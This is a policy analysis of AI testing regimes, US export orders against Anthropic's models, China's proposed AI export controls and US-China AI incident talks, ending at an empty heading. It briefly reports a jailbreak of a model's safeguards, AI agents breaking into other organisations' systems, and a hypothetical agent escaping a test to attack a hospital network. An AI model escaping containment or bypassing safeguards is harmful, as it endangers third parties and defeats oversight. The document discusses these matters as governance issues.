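Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main official testing body is CAISI, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its name was changed to match Trump's preferred term for AI. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but no power to stop a release.

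Trump added a second voluntary route with an executive order on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government up to 30 days with it before other trusted partners get access. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

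The order says it doesn't authorise any licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. David Sacks stressed this the day Trump signed the order, responding to fears of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it didn't release the text, the test measures or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to classify a hacking test, since publishing it would help attackers and let developers train for it, but it is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret too. Outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or what the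 government does when a model scores badly.

In practice, companies decide in their own frameworks which test results should change a release. Under its framework, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities. Companies can also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2026 for novel weapons.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. Each company will have an outside auditor, a review by its board and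 an internal team to check that these controls work.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for these steps. The companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

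An outside auditor could be a real improvement on companies checking themselves. But the announced steps don't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, so an auditor could report that every control was working while the company released a very dangerous model.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force meant to follow up on it. He said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton's deputy, Scott Kupor, wants officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims independently. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

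### State laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress, though neither makes a model pass a test.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

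New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours.

California's law makes the companies' frameworks partly binding, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise it has published. But each company chooses what to promise, so it could comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it.

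### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic was much more forceful than any of this. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

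The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A smaller group had access to Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the administration acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Officials said Anthropic hadn't responded seriously. Anthropic gave its side the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which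 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to. Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was playing down a serious flaw or the government had overreacted to a small one.

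Anthropic had already put Fable through voluntary testing. It says that in the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private firms helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually, and it argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That is probably right, since no company claims its safeguards are unbreakable. A developer could therefore comply fully with the voluntary system and still lose its product within days.

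### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

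The regulation is a poor fit for the order because it concerns particular countries, while the order applied worldwide, including to Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. Congress has been considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

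The department's best reply is probably that distillation makes access look like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. When a company gives a foreigner in the United States a finished program without its source code, the rules don't treat that as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code.

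Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the order a week later, so whether it was legal may remain undecided until the government issues a similar one.

### How the order ended

The order led to negotiations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, mostly ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, and for its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

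On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, and to report malicious activity to the government, according to the letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing future models.

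*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". So there was some kind of review, but neither the department nor Anthropic is known to have published what the model had to pass.

### Is this a licensing regime?

MacCarthy wrote in July that the United States had established a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials use export controls to decide whether a model is released to the public, only to approved users, or not at all.

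For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence and lost its product because it didn't have one. OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Altman said he didn't like the government picking customers. In July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

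But a licensing regime would normally require every developer of a strong enough model to apply, and would specify what they had to show. The June order named one company's two models and set no standard that another company could try to meet. The executive order signed ten days earlier disclaims licensing, and the Commerce Department isn't known to have sent another such letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, which seems a better description than MacCarthy's.

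The remaining pressure on developers is a fairly credible threat that the government will shut down a closed American model. It can do so overnight if it is willing to defend a weak legal case, and a developer presumably makes this less likely by sharing its models early. The threat is weaker against open weights, because nobody can recall them and export rules generally exempt them as published software.

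### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Several bills would replace this arrangement with a legal duty.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (House, 10 November 2026) | Require developers to give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers |
| FRONTIER Act (House, June 2026) | Require outside audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
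| Senate draft (September 2026) | Give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Require tests and independent evaluation, and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to setting a test that a model must pass, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

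Anthropic's draft seems to be a response to the events of June. It would require the department to persuade a judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A narrow jailbreak that found minor flaws would almost certainly not meet that standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

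Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's, and so would the Senate draft, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

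### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory for public AI services | Federal testing is voluntary; California, and New York from January 2027, require disclosure |
| What is tested | Mostly the content of answers | Mostly dangerous capabilities: hacking in the government's framework, biology and loss of control as well in the companies' own |
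| Who tests | The developer or a firm it hires; regulators can retest | The developer, with CAISI, the NSA and outside evaluators by agreement |
| Are open weights covered? | Apparently not, unless someone offers the model as a public service | No general exemption, but no federal duty to test either |
| Are results published? | Developers submit them to the regulator and needn't publish them | Companies publish many of their own; the government's cyber tests are classified |

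The evidence largely supports the usual summary that China requires tests aimed mainly at content, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot that fails the content test, even if it is otherwise harmless. An American company could find that its model was excellent at hacking banks and still release it without violating any federal testing rule.

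The American system is harsher than the summary suggests. The Chinese filing rules at least set out the pass marks in advance. Anthropic had no such marks, and the US government withdrew its models after launch, when withdrawal harmed customers most.

Neither the United States nor China requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, a weakness the two countries share. California's law comes closest because it applies to both open and closed models, but its computing threshold is high. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about a tenth of the computing needed to fall under the law. The model was still only months behind the frontier on AISI's short hacking tasks.

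MacCarthy suggests requiring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model has passed American safety tests before they offer it. This would reach most ordinary businesses, which get their models from a few large hosts. But it would do little to stop an attacker, who could download the same model from a site in another country.

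## What would China's proposed export controls change?

Under the proposal, Chinese companies would need a licence before transferring the core technology of their strongest models abroad, and couldn't export some AI capable of serious cyberattacks at all. Companies that publish weights would mostly get the licence automatically, so open releases could continue, but the government would have a legal procedure for delaying or blocking a release. The rules don't appear to have been final by early December 2026, when the only requirement in force was to register exports in advance.

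### What the ministries proposed

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other technologies without a licence but have to file the contract. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to the catalogue in Announcement 48 and gave the public until 15 November to comment.

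Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI items would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The previous revision was much smaller. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the July 2025 version, lists changes such as removing traditional building techniques and adding materials for battery electrodes.

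The law firm Akin describes the banned AI technologies in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They include:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models offered as a service after training on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data
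- high-performance AI agents for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work
- certain very accurate systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses China's borders

Colville adds that the thresholds for the first item cover escaping from sandboxes and self-replication, which are signs of a possible loss of control as well as of hacking skill. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model just because it was very good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think this may depend on whether a technology is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive targets. If so, the ban might not cover an ordinary coding model, even one that could do the same damage.

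AI that helps find software flaws would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too. This is much milder than Huang Li's proposal to forbid publishing any model that could find such flaws. But a model that finds a flaw can often also write the attack, so officials would have to decide which item covers it.

The other items that would need a licence include AI chip and memory designs, software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, advanced agents, and translation systems for Chinese and minority languages. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would also need a licence, even if the data stayed in China. A model would be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the developer met several other conditions, or if the data was already legally public.

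### Three tests for a frontier model

The item that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models. Besides the weights, this includes important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and techniques for making training or use more efficient. A model needs to meet only one of three tests, which the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) examined in detail:

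1. Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The first limit is the same as in California's law and a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It doesn't currently cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 20 October, a fifth of the limit.

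The second test is better suited to Chinese models. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. Developers who are short of chips like this design because they can build a very large model without running all of it every time. The computing needed for training depends largely on the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each piece of text, while the draft's size limit counts all the model's parameters.

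The third test is the vaguest. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms in China and abroad, but doesn't name any, and their rankings often disagree. Taken literally, the test would also control a fairly weak model that ranked among the ten safest. Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export. A new model has no usage to rank, so the usage measure would matter mainly for a company that offers a model online first and publishes or licenses the weights later.

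### A worked example

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token in the training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 12% of the 10^26 limit. To reach the limit, the developer would have to use about 333 trillion tokens or about eight times as many active parameters.

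But the model might have 2.5 trillion parameters in total and use only 2% of them for each token. It would then need a licence under the second test, even though it is far below the threshold in the first.

A developer could avoid the second test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The developer would lose little by doing so today, but the limit will become harder to avoid if models keep growing. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

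### Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek

Epoch AI counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk. They are Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Going by its name, one of the Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, as in the example above, the training took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

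None of DeepSeek's models is that large. But its V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in October, and Colville points out that Chinese state media treat OpenRouter's ranking as a measure of success abroad. If the ministries do the same, a relatively small model would meet the third test on popularity alone.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP? | Two trillion parameters? | Global top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
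| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Not needed, since it meets the second test |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No | Yes | Not needed, since it meets the second test |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No | No | Yes, if OpenRouter's usage ranking counts |

All three could therefore count as controlled models, but the new rules would have little effect on the weights of K3 and V4.1 Flash, because anyone can download them and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The same would apply to the Qwen model if its weights were public before the rules took effect. The exemption doesn't cover what the companies have kept private, so Moonshot, for example, would probably need a licence to sell K3's training code to a foreign company.

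### How a company could still supply a model abroad

The ministry said in its published Q&A that the main issue is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model that meets one of the three tests, the result depends on how the company supplies it.

| What the company does | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | No licence |
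| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Possibly an automatic licence |
| Installs the full model on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary licence |

Exempting API access makes sense because the weights stay on the developer's machines. A version small enough for a phone does leave the country, but the ministry presumably thinks it gives away much less than the full model. The ministry described these exemptions only for restricted models, so it isn't clear that a company could offer foreigners a model from the banned list, even through an API.

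The last two rows matter for companies that want to work with foreign cloud providers. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times. Amazon could keep hosting weights that were already public when the rules took effect. But to install an unpublished frontier model on Amazon's servers, Z.ai would probably need an ordinary licence, which the government could refuse.

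The automatic licence is the most important concession to open-weight developers, but nobody outside the government knows how it would work. MOFCOM promises that exports can basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Colville says China has never used automatic licences for technology exports. China has used them for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. A wait that long wouldn't matter much to Moonshot, which took 11 days to publish K3's weights after launching the model. But slow officials can turn a routine procedure into a serious obstacle, as happened to foreign buyers of Chinese rare earths in 2025.

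Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technology. A company whose next model met the threshold for malicious code couldn't get one, so it couldn't lawfully publish the weights. The exemption for public material probably wouldn't help either, because if a company could escape the rules by publishing first, there would be no reason to offer automatic licences for publication.

The draft would add an export check but no safety test. Companies would have to work out for themselves whether their technology meets the thresholds, and nothing announced so far requires an outside evaluator to examine a model before an automatic licence is issued. The draft would therefore fill only part of the gap left by the domestic filing rules, which don't appear to cover the publication of weights.

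### From July to the first registrations

MOFCOM had been consulting companies for months before the announcement. In July they discussed, among other things, whether foreigners should still be able to download the strongest models freely, which the October draft would mostly allow. The companies may have persuaded officials to accept a milder rule, or officials may never have seriously intended a stricter one. MOFCOM says only that it listened to leading companies and took the state of the industry into account.

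Until China issues the final rules, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including exports it had started but not finished. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement, and ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company must give its identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and its expected value.

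Those questions fit a sale better than an open release, which is free to anyone with an internet connection. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

Companies would have to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of the technology's owner. ChinaTalk links the last requirement to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, Beijing could treat a similar sale as a technology export, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad first.

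DeepSeek provided an early test. On 20 October it published DeepInfer, a system that makes AI models cheaper and faster to run. The draft counts techniques for running controlled models efficiently as part of their core technology, so it could cover DeepInfer even though DeepInfer isn't itself a model. Two days later, an account run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report names no products, but the timing is consistent with DeepInfer being one of them.

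If the account is right, both companies finished the process within six days. That is encouraging for developers, though the government had good reason to make the first cases go smoothly and publicise them. Registering is also easier than getting a licence, because the company is telling the ministry what it is exporting rather than asking for permission.

### Did the draft change what companies released?

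Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the weeks after the announcement. In November Tencent released Hy4 and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, both with less hacking ability than they might have had. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson, writing in Business Standard, describe these releases as following the government's proposal. The releases did come after it, but the article quotes no company that gives the draft as its reason.

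The draft could plausibly explain why Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking ability in particular. A model that is too good at writing attacks might fall under the export ban, while a slightly weaker one could get an automatic licence.

The timing makes it less likely that the draft prompted this work, at least at Tencent. Tencent made the change in Hy4's training data, which developers usually prepare long before they release a new flagship model, and Hy4 came out only a few weeks after 16 October. Moonshot may have had more time to react, because it compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked the precaution, so it could have made the change late in training. Either company might also have heard about the draft in advance, but neither was named in reports of the July discussions.

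The draft export controls are a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision. They would give open releases an automatic licence, so Alibaba had little reason under them to withhold a model unless it feared that the model would fall under the ban or that the licence would be less automatic than promised. Alibaba had already kept some of its best models closed before October, when the obvious reason was that it could charge for them.

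Companies also faced other pressures in the same direction. In October researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. American developers were already restricting their models most capable of hacking, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

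The draft probably reinforced a change that had already begun. The evidence of an effect would be stronger if a company cancelled a release it had promised, or if developers started building models with just under two trillion parameters.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method could remove the risk completely.

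### Safety, trade secrets or leverage?

MOFCOM presents the proposal as a safety measure. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warns that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems, and says the controls will help keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code technology supports this explanation, as does a proposed biomedical ban on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous.

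But safety doesn't explain most of the list. Chip designs and software for large computing clusters are valuable mainly because competitors could use them. Also, none of the AI items that Akin lists covers models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although the CAC and Tencent's chief scientist have both warned about AI and biology.

The draft's treatment of open weights is especially hard to justify on safety grounds. A company could publish a frontier model to the whole world with an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to install it on the servers of a single foreign hospital, where misuse is much less likely. A government worried mainly about misuse would be stricter about publication, which nobody can reverse.

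Protecting intellectual property explains more of the list. ChinaTalk puts the controls on frontier models, chips, memory and clusters mainly in this category. The draft covers private training methods and saved checkpoints as well as finished weights, and a foreign competitor would learn a lot from these. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who also describe the update as a way to keep core technologies in the country.

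Even so, Beijing is making it easy to publish weights. It seems to have decided that the influence and customers its companies gain from open models are worth the loss of some secrets. It also treats security and intellectual property as connected goals. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

Others see the proposal as a bargaining tool. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News called it a counterattack against American limits on AI chips. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling that steadier relations with the West "do not mean it will stand still". China has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it to an American company. The addition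 gave Beijing a say in any sale.

China also imposes and suspends other export controls during disputes with Washington. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Ministry of Commerce extended its suspension of controls on exports of gallium and several other materials to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027.

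Restricting AI models would give Beijing less leverage than restricting minerals. A factory that needs gallium has to keep buying it, while a start-up that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. Some American officials would also be pleased if Chinese models became harder to get. Beijing could still threaten to withhold future models. Doing so would hurt the American companies that build on them, but China would lose foreign users.

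MOFCOM denies that the controls target any country, but it promises extra help for members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation, so it evidently plans to treat some countries better than others. Colville thinks the controls are mostly meant to monitor exports for now, but that they also give the ministries leverage, whether or not the ministries planned to use it.

Safety seems a convincing reason for the ban on malicious code, but protecting trade secrets seems to explain most of the licensing rules better. Leverage may be only a side effect, but it would still be useful to Beijing even if its original reasons were sincere. Whatever the motive, developers face the same practical risk that officials could stop granting a particular licence automatically.

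### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November, and China does not seem to have published a final catalogue by early December. Two days after the deadline, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed that the comment period was over but still described the additions as proposed. A 3 December article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), also described them that way.

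China announced new export controls on robots, including some of their software, on 30 November. The controls take effect on 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). They cover goods with both civilian and military uses. They are separate from the AI proposal and don't bring it into force.

The last revision of the catalogue took about six months. MOFCOM published the draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and adopted it in July. At the same pace, MOFCOM would adopt the AI rules around April 2027, though a longer and more contentious list could take more time.

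Until the rules take effect, the exemption for public material gives developers a reason to publish quickly. Anything already published would fall outside the new controls, even if the same model would later have needed a licence. ChinaTalk expects this to encourage companies to rush out models that exceed the thresholds. Companies would still have to register first, so MOFCOM should at least know about the releases in advance.

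## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI risk?

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold talks on AI risk and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say Trump and Xi also agreed that people should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has publicly accepted a duty to test a model, delay one or report an incident, and there is no good evidence yet that the warning channel is working.

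### Before 2026

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration said that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The signatories promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but took on no specific duties.

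Later that month President Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, and their governments agreed to start talks on AI. According to an October 2026 account by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered AI's risks and global governance. CCTV lists no second session before Trump revived the idea two years later.

Biden and Xi agreed on one specific point in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also affirmed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The nuclear point is clear because it covers a single decision and specifies who must make it. It was probably easy for both sides to accept, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

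### A dialogue with two names

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He added that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead.

The Chinese announcement came five days later and was much vaguer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the two governments would hold a dialogue. He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. The omission matters for open weights because Bessent's aim, taken literally, would require Chinese companies to stop publishing their strongest models,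 which anyone can download. The later announcements don't repeat that aim.

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is about trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

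Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September, and each government published its own account. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments were to hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and have a channel for "SI incidents".

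According to China's readout, Xi told Trump that they could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). CCTV's summary of the outcome is close to the American one. It lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next session in November and a channel for incidents.

The two accounts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. The White House says both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". CCTV calls the talks the "China-US AI dialogue" and reports that Trump imposed the new term on his own government. So Beijing either didn't agree to the term or didn't think the agreement applied to its own media.

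The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. This makes little difference to the substance of the dialogue, but the name could mislead people into thinking the talks are only about losing control of systems far smarter than people.

American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Xi, by contrast, had just helped launch an international AI organisation in Shanghai.

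### The incident channel

Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The summer's run of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems presumably prompted the idea of a channel, but it could also cover a terrorist's use of a published model or a mistake by a military system.

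People often compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, told CCTV that he had discussed something similar. The original was an encrypted telegraph link, not a telephone. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum for it in June 1963 and had it running that August.

The AI channel has taken longer. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already operating. Later accounts make that doubtful. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, said that Bessent was still talking about establishing it on 10 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the two sides had yet to settle the details. Perhaps Rudd meant an informal arrangement between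 officials. No public account describes anyone using the channel, though governments might not disclose a warning sent through it.

The two sides still have to work out how to handle an AI accident that could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States but can't tell whether a runaway agent or American spies are responsible. A quick warning from Washington might prevent retaliation.

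But the company would first have to tell Washington about the escape, and Jay Clayton's task force is still only considering making such reports mandatory. Beijing might then doubt the warning, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also claim that an agent had escaped. A warning would be more convincing if it came with evidence such as the agent's logs, and if the two sides had agreed beforehand what to send. Neither has announced any such arrangement.

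### Bessent's speech on testing

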